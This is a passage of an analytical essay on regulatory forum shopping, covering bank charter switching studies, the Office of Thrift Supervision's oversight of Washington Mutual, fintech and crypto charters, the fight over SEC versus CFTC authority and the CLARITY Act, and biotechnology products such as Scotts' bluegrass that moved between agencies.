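Richard Rosen's work supports a more favourable view of switching regulators. In *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), he concluded that regulators specialise, so a bank that changes strategy can do better under a new one. He also found that some banks were escaping examiners who wanted a "quiet life", meaning as little work as possible. His earlier working paper, *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (2001), described evidence for this from 1,522 switches between 1983 and 1999. Banks were more likely to switch when they were changing their mix of loans, and when their risk was rising or falling sharply. If banks had switched only to take more risk, those becoming safer would have had no reason to leave. Average return on equity rose from 9.98% in the year before a switch to 11.43% in the year after.

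Rosen's 2005 article extended the data to 1977–2003 and left recently merged banks out of the main analysis. Banks that switched before 1992 became no more profitable. Among those that switched later, return on assets rose by 0.21 percentage points over five years relative to similar banks, about a fifth of the average return. To test whether switchers had become riskier, Rosen used banks that never switched to predict how many switchers would fail within five years. The predicted failure rate was 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.46%.

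Rosen's and Rezende's findings on failures appear to conflict, but both could be right because they used different comparison groups. Suppose that 1% of sound banks and 4% of weak banks fail over some period. A weak bank switches charter, receives a sound bank's rating and carries on as before, so its chance of failure stays at 4%. Rosen's method would show no added risk because it compares the bank with other weak banks, while Rezende's would show four times the risk because it compares the bank with others that have the same rating. Even if switching doesn't make the bank more likely to fail, it can harm the public, because a better rating delays a supervisor in making the bank raise capital or stop making bad loans.

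The period studied also matters. Only 0.17% of the banks in Rosen's test that switched between 1992 and 2001 failed within five years. With about a thousand switches in that decade, that is one or two banks, too few to reveal much about safety. Rezende's data include the 2008 financial crisis, when weak banks failed in large numbers. Rosen also found that later switchers failed more often than banks with similar profits and finances, though he attributed this to their improved profits, which had put them in a safer comparison group.

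Results from other periods are less favourable. According to American Banker's *Research Scan*, an earlier study by Rosen found that banks that switched between 1980 and 1993 performed worse than similar banks that stayed. He suspected their managers of hiding bad news from examiners who knew the bank. In a working paper for the OCC, Whalen (2002) also investigated whether rivalry made supervision more efficient or more lax and, according to Rosen, found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charter.

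The studies all find that switching charters can help a bank, through higher profits or a more lenient rating. They do not establish whether the public usually loses, because a bank may report better results for several years whether it left an obstructive examiner or an honest one.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The strongest accusations of forum shopping concern the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw thrifts, savings institutions that specialise in home loans. The agency relied on fees from the firms it supervised for its funding, and the largest of them, Washington Mutual (WaMu), provided 12 to 15% of its budget from 2005 to 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported that the agency's director, John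 Reich, had called WaMu his "biggest constituent" while preparing to meet its chief executive.

In 2005 WaMu decided to replace its low-risk, 30-year fixed-rate mortgages with riskier loans that it could sell on Wall Street. OTS examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's lending standards and internal controls, yet the agency rated WaMu satisfactory until 2008 and never used its formal enforcement powers. It relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank had fixed hundreds of problems, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). In March 2008 the OTS had WaMu's board pass a resolution to correct the bank's weaknesses, but the resolution dealt only with its immediate need for cash. The OTS and WaMu reached a broader agreement in September, the month the bank failed.

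The FDIC insured WaMu's deposits, so it had more to lose than the OTS if the bank failed. Every year from 2005 to 2008, it asked to take part in examinations, and the OTS resisted. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that WaMu was high-risk before getting access, but the FDIC needed access to find that out. The OTS eventually let FDIC examiners in but limited their review of home-loan files. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed* reported that Senate investigators concluded the OTS was more focused on blocking the FDIC than on regulating WaMu. In 2008 the FDIC wanted to downgrade WaMu's rating from 3 to 4, but the OTS didn't agree until seven days before the bank closed.

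WaMu had about $300 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest in American banking history. JPMorgan Chase bought it at no cost to the insurance fund, but Agarwal and colleagues noted that the failure would have emptied the fund without a buyer. IndyMac, another OTS thrift, had failed earlier that summer and used up 24% of the fund. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OTS had let IndyMac count $18 million received in May 2008 as capital it had held in March, which kept the bank in the top capital category.

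Countrywide Financial, one of the largest mortgage lenders, is the clearest case of a firm choosing the OTS. In 2007 it converted its bank to a thrift, which ended its supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, attributed the move to closer OCC scrutiny of property appraisals and to the Federal Reserve's dislike of option mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due. The insurer American International Group (AIG) came under the OTS because it owned a thrift. A London unit of AIG sold guarantees on mortgage securities, and the government had to rescue the company in 2008 when it could not honour those guarantees.

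In an April 2011 report, Senate staff accused the OTS of long promoting the interests of the firms it regulated (The Regulatory Review, *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, 2011). By then Congress had voted to abolish the agency. The Dodd-Frank Act required the OCC to absorb its operations by July 21, 2011, according to HousingWire.

### Shopping or mortgages?

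Firms' choice of OTS as their regulator may not have caused the disasters they suffered. Thrifts specialised in home loans, so a collapse in house prices would have hurt them badly under any supervisor. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General blamed WaMu's failure mainly on management's high-risk lending, which broke down when the mortgage market collapsed in mid-2007.

The timing also limits how much forum shopping can explain. WaMu was already under the OTS when it adopted its risky strategy. Countrywide changed regulator only months before the market collapsed, so it had made most of its bad loans under its previous supervisors. The Cato Institute adds that the British bank Northern Rock collapsed although it had no choice of regulator, and that few developed countries have more than one bank supervisor. It argues that most of the world would have escaped the crisis if competition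 between regulators had driven it.

That argument shows that banks can fail without forum shopping, but forum shopping may still have made a difference in the United States. A stricter supervisor could have made WaMu lend less or hold more capital before 2007, even though it could not have saved the housing market. The inspectors general concluded that the OTS should have downgraded WaMu sooner and used its formal powers. It is harder to say how much this would have helped because the FDIC did not challenge WaMu's overall rating until 2008 either, and procedural hurdles deterred it from using its own enforcement powers.

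The mortgage business therefore better explains why these firms got into trouble, while lenient supervision helps explain why WaMu's problems went uncorrected for so long. There is good evidence that Countrywide preferred a different regulator and then switched to it, but little evidence that the switch made its losses much worse. At WaMu, the damage came from a supervisor that had grown close to the bank because it was the supervisor's largest source of fees, and this did not require WaMu to switch regulators.

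### New charters for fintech firms

Fintech (financial technology) firms lend, move money or hold digital assets, often without being banks. A non-bank firm usually needs a separate licence in each state, and a non-bank lender must also obey each state's limit on interest rates. Firms can avoid some of these requirements in several ways.

| Route | Main supervisor | Attraction for the firm |
|---|---|---|
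| Special national fintech charter | OCC | Nationwide business without state licences or deposit-taking |
| Industrial loan company | A state, usually Utah, and the FDIC | Insured deposits, with no Federal Reserve supervision of the parent |
| Partner bank | The partner's supervisors | Use of another company's charter |
| Wyoming crypto bank | Wyoming | Deposits and crypto custody without deposit insurance |
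| National trust bank | OCC | Nationwide custody of assets without insured deposits |

In 2018 the OCC began accepting applications for the special fintech charter from firms that do not take deposits. New York's financial regulator and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors sued. They argued that a company without deposits is not in the business of banking, so the OCC had no power to charter it. New York also feared that high-cost lenders would escape its interest-rate cap. A federal judge sided with New York in 2019. In *Lacewell v. OCC* (2021), an appeals court reversed the decision without settling whether the OCC had that power, because no such firm had applied and New York had not yet suffered harm. Some fintech firms chose full bank charters instead. Varo obtained a national bank charter in 2020, and SoFi obtained one in 2022 after buying a small national bank. Both got a single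 national supervisor but had to meet the ordinary requirements for insured banks.

Industrial loan companies are an older exception. They can take insured deposits, but a 1987 law lets commercial companies own them without Federal Reserve supervision of the whole group. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 and withdrew in 2007 after strong opposition from banks and others. The FDIC approved applications from the payments company Square and the student-loan company Nelnet in 2020, and from Ford and General Motors in January 2026. The FDIC examines the bank, but no agency has the Federal Reserve's general authority over the parent. This arrangement may spare a carmaker supervision designed for banks, but when the parent is a financial firm, trouble elsewhere in the group can reach the bank, as AIG's collapse showed in another setting.

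Other firms use a partner bank's charter. The fintech firm finds the customer, the bank makes the loan, and the fintech firm often buys the loan soon after. Federal law lets the bank charge borrowers across the country the interest rate its home state allows, so a bank in a state without a cap can charge rates that the fintech firm could not charge itself in the borrower's state. Critics say the fintech firm is the true lender in such deals. In 2020 the OCC adopted a rule treating a national bank as the true lender if the loan agreement named it as the lender or if it funded the loan. Congress repealed the rule the following year, which left courts and state regulators to examine who really bears the risk.

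Partnerships can also leave customers unsure who is responsible for their money. Synapse, a company that connected fintech apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024. Its records did not match those of its partner banks, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their accounts. The court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. Supervisors had authority over the banks, but Synapse kept many of the records showing which customer owned what.

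### Trust charters and stablecoins

Crypto firms have increasingly sought national trust charters, which traditionally served companies that look after other people's assets. Anchorage Digital became the first crypto firm to receive one in 2021. On December 12, 2025, the OCC conditionally approved new trust banks for Circle and Ripple and the conversion of three state trust companies, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos. A trust bank that takes no insured deposits can generally keep its parent outside Federal Reserve supervision, so banks complained that crypto firms would get the prestige of a national charter without the full obligations. The firms replied that they were accepting federal supervision. For the three converting companies, the OCC would replace a state as the main supervisor, which is not necessarily a move to a weaker regulator.

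These applications came as Congress created another choice of supervisor. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. An issuer can operate through a subsidiary of an insured bank, obtain federal approval from the OCC, or choose state supervision if it has no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding. This choice is separate from the crypto industry's dispute over whether the SEC or the CFTC should regulate trading in other tokens.

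The Act restricts forum shopping in two ways. A committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must find that a state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A state issuer that grows past $10 billion must move to federal supervision within 360 days, stop issuing new coins until it is back under the limit, or obtain a waiver. The largest issuers therefore cannot easily threaten to leave for a friendlier state, but smaller ones can. States may still compete for these smaller issuers through fees, speed and the intensity of examinations, because similar rules do not guarantee similar supervision. In the rotation study, state examiners gave better ratings than federal examiners did under the same rules. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, so evidence on failures will take years to accumulate.

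### How the Federal Reserve can undo a charter choice

A charter allows a company to call itself a bank, but it does not guarantee direct access to the payment system. A bank also needs a master account at one of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. The account holds the bank's dollars and lets it send payments directly to other banks. A bank without one must pay another bank to move its money, and that bank can end the arrangement.

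Custodia Bank's Wyoming charter did not get it a master account at the Federal Reserve. Wyoming created the charter for crypto banks in 2019. It required them to hold liquid assets worth at least as much as their deposits, but did not require deposit insurance. Custodia received its charter in 2020 and applied for a master account that October. It later applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have given it a federal supervisor. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve Board rejected its membership application, citing the risks of its crypto business, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused the account.

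Custodia sued, arguing that a 1980 law, under which Federal Reserve services "shall be available" to eligible banks, entitled every such bank to an account. The Federal Reserve replied that its Reserve Banks may accept deposits but do not have to. A district court agreed with the Federal Reserve in 2024, and a panel of the Tenth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision two to one in October 2025. The dissenting judge thought the law left the Reserve Banks no such discretion.

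The ruling gives a Reserve Bank something close to a veto over a state's choice of whom to charter. A firm that needs approval from two bodies gains much less by shopping for one of them, as the earlier lobbying example showed. This power protects the payment system from a state that charters weak banks to attract business. It also lets Federal Reserve officials block a sound business model that a state legislature has approved. Applicants may wait years for an answer.

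Since 2022, the Federal Reserve's guidelines have divided banks that apply for accounts into three tiers, which makes some charters more useful than others. Banks with federal deposit insurance face the lightest review. Uninsured banks under federal supervision, such as national trust banks, face a stricter one, and uninsured state banks without a federal supervisor face the strictest. A crypto firm that swaps a state charter for a national trust charter may therefore improve its chances of getting an account, though neither the OCC's approval nor the GENIUS Act entitles it to one.

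The barrier is now lower. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on a limited "payment account" that would pay no interest, provide no credit and cap the balance a firm could hold. In March 2026 the Kansas City Reserve Bank granted a limited account to Kraken, a crypto firm with the same kind of Wyoming charter as Custodia. Such accounts expose the Federal Reserve to less risk than full ones, but they make a lightly regulated state charter more valuable to firms choosing where to apply.

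## How the crypto industry lobbied for a different regulator

A crypto firm can apply for a bank charter, but the industry needed a new statute to move oversight of token trading from one federal agency to another. Starting in 2022, it campaigned to make the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, the main supervisor of crypto trading in place of the SEC. The Senate blocked the latest bill in September 2026, but by then the two agencies had given the industry much of what it wanted without new legislation.

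### What each agency covers

Anyone who sells a security to the American public must register it with the SEC and publish details of the business behind it, unless an exemption applies. Exchanges and brokers that deal in securities must register too. The CFTC regulates contracts whose value depends on something else, such as futures on wheat, oil or bitcoin.

The *Howey* test usually determines whether a token sale counts as the sale of a security. It comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that these deals were investment contracts, a type of security, because buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from the efforts of others. A start-up that sells tokens to fund the building of a network is in much the same position as the orange company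 if buyers expect its work to raise the tokens' price. Bitcoin has no company behind it, and the CFTC declared it a commodity when Timothy Massad was the agency's chairman, between 2014 and 2017.

Resales are harder to classify, because someone who buys a token on an exchange may not know who sold it. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the crypto company Ripple had sold securities when it sold tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them anonymously on exchanges. Another judge in the same court rejected that distinction later that month.

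If a token is not a security, no federal agency supervises its everyday trading. Congress wrote commodities law mainly for futures. Buyers in the spot market, where commodities are sold for immediate delivery, were traditionally merchants who wanted the grain or oil and could look after themselves. The CFTC can punish fraud and manipulation in that market, but it cannot make a spot exchange register, submit to examinations or keep customers' money separate from its own. Crypto exchanges, by contrast, hold assets for millions of ordinary customers. Many operate under state money-transmitter licences, which lawmakers designed for companies that send payments.

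The CFTC is much smaller than the SEC. For fiscal 2026, it requested 650 staff and the SEC requested more than 4,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Must Clear Path for Smaller CFTC Under Crypto Market Bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo* (2026) reports that the CFTC has lost over a fifth of its staff since late 2024, including economists, enforcement staff and supervisors. In April 2026, its chairman, Michael Selig, held the only filled seat on its five-seat commission.

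| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 4,000 requested for fiscal 2026 | Fewer than 550 in February 2026 |
| Yearly budget | About $2.1 billion in fiscal 2025 | About $365 million |
| Before a public sale | The issuer must register and disclose, or qualify for an exemption | No duty on the seller of a spot commodity |
| Trading platforms | Must register if they trade securities | Must register for derivatives, but not for spot trading alone |
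| Customer protection | Conduct rules for brokers, and limited cover if a broker fails | Separate accounts for customers' money at futures brokers, with no such cover |
| Private lawsuits | Broad rights for misled investors | Narrower rights |

Selig told the House Agriculture Committee that the CFTC was running more efficiently than ever, partly because it uses AI tools to monitor markets. Kristin Johnson, a former Democratic commissioner, doubted that the agency could take on more work without more money. The CFTC was also dealing with new disputes over prediction markets. One lawyer expected it to leave registration and routine examinations of crypto firms to the National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body.

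### FTX asks for the CFTC

In August 2022, the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, made the first serious attempt to put the agency in charge. Debbie Stabenow, the Democratic chair, and John Boozman, the senior Republican, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which would have given the CFTC authority over spot trading in tokens that were not securities. The bill would have required exchanges to register, keep customers' assets separate and pay fees to fund the agency.

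Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was the bill's best-known industry supporter. He had testified before both agriculture committees that year, and FTX owned LedgerX, a derivatives business that the CFTC already regulated. Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, later told senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in fourteen months about a LedgerX application. Smaller crypto developers disliked the bill because they thought it would suit large exchanges and burden software projects that could not register. George Stigler expected industries to seek an advantage of this kind over rivals from regulation.

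FTX collapsed in November 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and the bill died without a committee vote. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The bill would have banned firms from using customers' assets as their own, as FTX had done, though Bankman-Fried's support made it look like an attempt to escape scrutiny. LedgerX, which the CFTC supervised, still had its customers' money when the rest of the group went bankrupt. But the bill would have done little for most of FTX's customers, who used its main exchange in the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried may also have expected to break the rule without being caught by an agency as small as the CFTC.

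### FIT21 and the election money

The next bill, the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), passed the House in May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, with support from 71 Democrats. A token's regulator would have depended largely on how decentralised its network was. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, objected that the bill would create new gaps in investor protection, and the Senate never voted on it.

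The industry then spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. Tens of millions went toward defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. By mid-September 2026 the industry had spent another $206 million on that year's midterms, more than any other corporate interest.

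The effect of the money is hard to measure. As Davis-Diver points out, crypto groups mostly back candidates who would win anyway, so their high success rate exaggerates their power. House support barely changed between FIT21, which won 67% of the votes cast in 2024, and its successor, which won 69% in 2025. After Brown's defeat, the Banking Committee approved a crypto bill under his Republican successor as chair, Tim Scott. But Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, so they would have taken over the committee even if Brown had kept his. The money may have had more influence on politicians who feared becoming the next target, but that is hard to detect in voting records.

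### How the CLARITY Act would divide authority

FIT21's successor, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), would give the SEC authority over fundraising and the CFTC authority over most trading. Under the House version, the SEC would supervise a token when its creators first sold it. The token would pass to the CFTC as a "digital commodity" once its network reached "maturity", which Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Decentralization Era Takes Shape as CLARITY Act Advances* describes as no more than 20% control by affiliated entities. The network would also have to work, run on public code and operate under rules that no single party could change alone.

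A project could certify its own network as mature, and the certification would take effect unless the SEC objected within 60 days. Tokens on less mature networks could also trade on CFTC-registered exchanges if their issuers published regular reports. The CFTC would therefore supervise much of the trading from the start, while the SEC would keep some control over issuers and insiders until the network matured.

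Suppose a company holds 35% of the tokens on a network it built and gives 16% to a foundation that it describes as independent. Unless the foundation counts as an affiliate, the company now holds 19% and meets the 20% limit, even though the same engineers may still run the network. Meeting the limit this way would be both regulatory arbitrage and forum shopping. House committees adjusted the threshold to prevent what critics called "decentralization theater", but firms can plan around any numerical limit on ownership.

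Massad saw a larger loophole in the bill's exemption for decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which software carries out trades without a company holding the customers' assets. In *Written Statement of Timothy G. Massad*, Massad (2025) told the Senate Banking Committee that the exemption also covered businesses that run the websites through which people use the software. It applied to nearly anything of value recorded on a blockchain, which could include an ordinary share in digital form. Firms could then move existing business in stocks and derivatives onto such platforms and avoid both agencies' rules.

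### The bill in Congress

The House passed the CLARITY Act on July 17, 2025, by 294 votes to 134, according to Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025). In the Senate, the bill needed approval from both the Agriculture Committee and the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC. The Agriculture Committee approved its part early in 2026, including a provision that would let the CFTC collect fees from the crypto firms it registered. The Banking Committee postponed its session in January and approved the bill in May by 15 votes to 9, with all 13 Republicans and two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, in favour. Catenaa reported that Elizabeth Warren, who filed 44 amendments, argued that companies could avoid investor protections by moving their business onto a blockchain.

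By July, Congress had largely agreed on how to divide authority between the agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*, and the remaining obstacles were ethics rules and stablecoins. Democrats wanted to stop senior officials, including President Trump, from profiting from crypto while in office. Banks feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins if crypto companies could pay holders something like interest.

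On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. The four were Susan Collins, Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Thom Tillis, according to the Senate roll call quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *The Fourth Republican 'No' Was Susan Collins* (2026). Tillis supported the bill but switched his vote to no because Senate rules let only a member of the winning side ask for another vote, and the majority leader, John Thune, was absent. If Tillis and Thune had both voted yes, the bill would have had 51 votes, still nine short.

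The other three Republicans said they were worried about lending by community banks. Scattered customers rarely pay to fight a firm's choice of regulator, but banks had a great deal to lose and opposed this bill. They wanted to protect their deposits and had no particular stake in whether the SEC or the CFTC supervised token trading, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators regard the CFTC. The crypto industry had nearly won the argument about its regulator but lost on other parts of the same bill.

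Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading Republican supporter of the CLARITY Act, renewed her case for the bill in November. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the bill had not passed by November 14. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The agencies redraw the boundary

While the bill was stuck, the agencies changed the boundary themselves. The SEC under Gensler had sued crypto companies including Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. It dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, about five weeks after Trump took office, and later abandoned most of its other crypto lawsuits. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry.

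On March 17, 2026, the SEC and the CFTC issued a joint interpretation that sorted crypto assets into five categories and treated most tokens as non-securities. In April the SEC gave certain trading apps and digital wallets five years of relief from registering as brokers. By August it was preparing a rule to exempt some token sales from securities requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Agencies to Set Crypto Policy as Bill Stalls, Limiting Industry's Gains* (2026).

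These steps gave the industry part of what the CLARITY Act would have given it. They removed many tokens from the SEC's supervision, but they could not give the CFTC the power to supervise spot exchanges, because only Congress can do that. In December 2025 the CFTC let futures exchanges that it already regulated offer spot crypto trading, but other exchanges could still operate without registering. Many tokens that had been under the disputed authority of a strict regulator could therefore trade on exchanges that neither agency supervised. The bill would at least have required those exchanges to register with a regulator.

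How long the changes last depends on the form that each one took.

| Form | Example | What a later administration would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement decision | Dropped lawsuits | Bring new cases, though usually not the same ones |
| Agency statement | Relief for apps and wallets | Withdraw it |
| Interpretation | The joint categories of March 2026 | Issue a new one, without asking for public comment |
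| Formal rule | The planned exemption for token sales | Propose a replacement, take comments and defend it in court |
| Statute | The CLARITY Act, if it passes | Persuade Congress to change the law |

A new president could begin quickly, as Trump did, by naming new chairmen. Undoing a formal rule would probably take a year or more, and firms might successfully challenge the new policy, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute after *Loper Bright*. The same principle weakens the industry's current protection, because a court hearing an investor's lawsuit can apply the *Howey* test itself and find that a token was sold as a security, whatever the agencies wrote in March. The industry still wants a law for the reason Atkins gave CNBC, that "statute is the way to future-proof something", as quoted in CoinMarketCap's *What Happens to Crypto if the CLARITY Act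 Fails?*.

### Was the law unclear?

The industry's main complaint is that the SEC regulated by enforcement. The agency sued companies instead of writing rules for tokens, and left others to work out from the court decisions what was legal. Firms that wanted to comply struggled to do so because rules for stock exchanges assume brokers, clearing houses and paper records that crypto exchanges do not use. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quoted Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, who called it "an abomination" that tens of millions of Americans were buying products without clear oversight. Industry executives deny that they want the CFTC as their regulator in order to avoid scrutiny.

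Massad accepts part of this. He called the SEC's lawsuits a "whack-a-mole strategy" and said they had not been enough. But he told senators that the SEC had won most of its cases about what counts as a security, especially those about a token's first sale, and that the campaign to rewrite the test came largely from people who disliked those decisions. The conflicting rulings of July 2023 show that each side is partly right, since firms had fair warning about selling new tokens to raise money but much less about reselling them on exchanges.

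Massad's alternative would have closed the gap without redefining a security. He and Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, proposed that the SEC and CFTC write joint standards for any platform that trades bitcoin or ether, the two tokens that almost everyone agrees are not securities. The standards would cover every token on the platform, and the SEC would keep its authority over any that were securities. An exchange would gain little by arguing about a token's category. Massad had led the CFTC, so he had no obvious reason to defend the SEC's jurisdiction. His proposal shows that Congress could have supplied clear rules without making the strictness of supervision depend on a token's category.

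Supporters of the bill also warn that firms will leave the country. Selig told the House Agriculture Committee in April that a failure to legislate could drive some companies overseas, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have already adopted clear rules for digital assets. The warning is plausible, since FTX ran its main business from the Bahamas. It is a weaker argument for choosing the CFTC, because a clear statute enforced by the SEC would also remove the legal uncertainty. Most countries have a single market regulator, and both Atkins and Lee Reiners, a Duke University lecturer who criticised the CLARITY Act, have supported merging the SEC and the CFTC.

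Critics also doubt that the CFTC is suited to overseeing a market full of ordinary customers. Bart Naylor of the consumer group Public Citizen said that it lacked the staff and experience, and called the crypto market "flypaper for scammers". The fees in the Senate bill would help pay for staff but would also make the agency partly dependent on the firms it supervised, though an exchange could not take its fees to another federal agency as a bank can.

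### The CFTC, or whichever agency is lenient?

Crypto firms still wanted to move to the CFTC after Atkins took over a friendlier SEC. They continued to lobby for the CLARITY Act through 2025 and 2026, and spent more on the midterms than they had on the previous congressional races. This suggests that they did not simply prefer whichever agency was easier at the time.

The industry preferred the CFTC to the SEC even before the change, although the CFTC was not lenient under Behnam. In the year to September 2023, nearly half of the cases it brought involved digital assets, and that November the exchange Binance agreed to pay $2.7 billion to settle one of them. The law the CFTC applied probably attracted the industry more than the attitude of its officials did. A fraud case threatens a firm that has cheated its customers, whereas a ruling that most tokens are securities could make an honest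 exchange's ordinary business illegal.

That makes a preference for the CFTC's milder statute more likely than a preference for whichever agency is currently lenient, but it does not show that firms valued the CFTC's expertise. They may have wanted a law mainly to protect themselves from a future SEC chairman as hostile as Gensler. They readily accepted relief from the SEC when Atkins offered it, which suggests that they cared less about who supervised them than about how light the supervision was and how long it would stay that way. The test is also imperfect because the president appoints both chairmen, so the CFTC became friendlier at about the same time as the SEC. The midterm money may not all have gone toward this one bill, either.

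A bill that also gave the CFTC the SEC's powers and budget would make these motives easier to tell apart. Exchanges that wanted to avoid securities law would probably reject the bill and rely on the March 2026 interpretation, even though the next administration could withdraw it.

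## How biotechnology products are moved between agencies

Biotechnology companies have often been able to change regulators without a new law, whereas crypto exchanges needed Congress to put them under the CFTC. Three federal agencies already have powers that could cover most biotechnology products, and a company can sometimes change which agency's powers apply by changing how it makes a product or what it says the product is for.

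### The Coordinated Framework

The division of authority dates from June 1986, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. The framework relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes and created no new agency. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* attributes this choice to an assumption that genetic engineering posed no special risks. An engineered product could then go to whichever agency already handled similar products.

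The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates engineered plants through its authority over plant pests, which are organisms that injure or sicken plants. The EPA regulates pesticides, including any that an engineered plant produces. The FDA covers most food, animal feed, drugs and medical devices. A maize plant that makes its own insecticide can therefore fall under all three agencies. If the developer instead makes the maize resistant to a weedkiller, the EPA regulates the weedkiller but not the plant, and the FDA's food review is voluntary. Any mandatory review of the plant would then come from USDA, whose authority depends on some connection with a plant pest.

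In an early law-review article, Fogelman warned that these overlaps might encourage forum shopping. A field trial that misses the planting season is delayed by a year, so a developer has good reason to look for the fastest agency. Fogelman also pointed out gaps between the agencies' powers. The White House later acknowledged that small and mid-sized companies found the system hard to navigate.

In each of the following disputes, the choice of regulator turned on a legal definition.

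| Product | Question that decided the regulator | Who wanted what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotts' bluegrass | Does it contain anything from a plant pest? | Scotts wanted to avoid USDA review | USDA agreed in 2011 |
| Gene-edited livestock | Is a change to an animal's genes a drug? | Pork producers wanted USDA instead of the FDA | The FDA kept control |
| Oxitec's mosquitoes | Is the aim to prevent disease or to reduce mosquitoes? | Oxitec supported a move to the EPA | The EPA took over in 2017 |
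| Cell-cultured meat | Is it meat if no animal was slaughtered? | Cattle producers wanted USDA, while many supporters of the new products leaned toward the FDA | Both agencies share it |
| Laboratory-developed tests | Is a test a device or a service? | Laboratories wanted to keep the FDA out | A court agreed in 2025 |

### Scotts' bluegrass

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so homeowners could spray a whole lawn and kill only the weeds. At the time, USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) reviewed most engineered crops, largely because of how developers made them. Developers usually carried new genes into a plant with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, and switched the genes on with DNA from plant viruses. The bacterium and the viruses both count as plant pests. Ledford's *USDA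 Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* describes how Scotts avoided both by firing genes into the grass on tiny metal particles and using DNA only from other plants.

Scotts wrote to APHIS in September 2010 asking it to confirm that the grass fell outside its rules, and the agency agreed on July 1, 2011. APHIS's *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) explains that bluegrass is not a plant pest, that the DNA came from thale cress, rice and maize, which are not plant pests either, and that the method used to modify the grass did not involve one. The decision did not depend on whether the grass might spread or cross with nearby plants.

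USDA can also restrict noxious weeds, whether or not they are genetically engineered, but it declined to use that power. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Hole in the Regulation of GMOs that Kudzu Could Fit Through*, the department scored bluegrass 24 out of 32 for weediness but found too little evidence of harm to list it. The score also applied to ordinary bluegrass, which already grows in lawns and pastures across the country, so a listing would have been awkward. Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, warned Scotts that its grass could contaminate other farmers' pastures and urged the company to prevent this, but after the two decisions his department had no rule that could force it to.

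This case meets three parts of the four-part test of evidence for forum shopping. Scotts stated its preference in its letter, the grass went from probable review to none, and an unusually close comparison shows the change in treatment. Scotts had also engineered a creeping bentgrass to survive glyphosate, using the conventional route. eNews Park Forest reported that the bentgrass escaped from a test plot in Oregon and cost the company a $500,000 fine. The bluegrass took less than ten months to clear. USDA was still considering the bentgrass in 2011 and cleared it only around January 2017, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts' and Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017).

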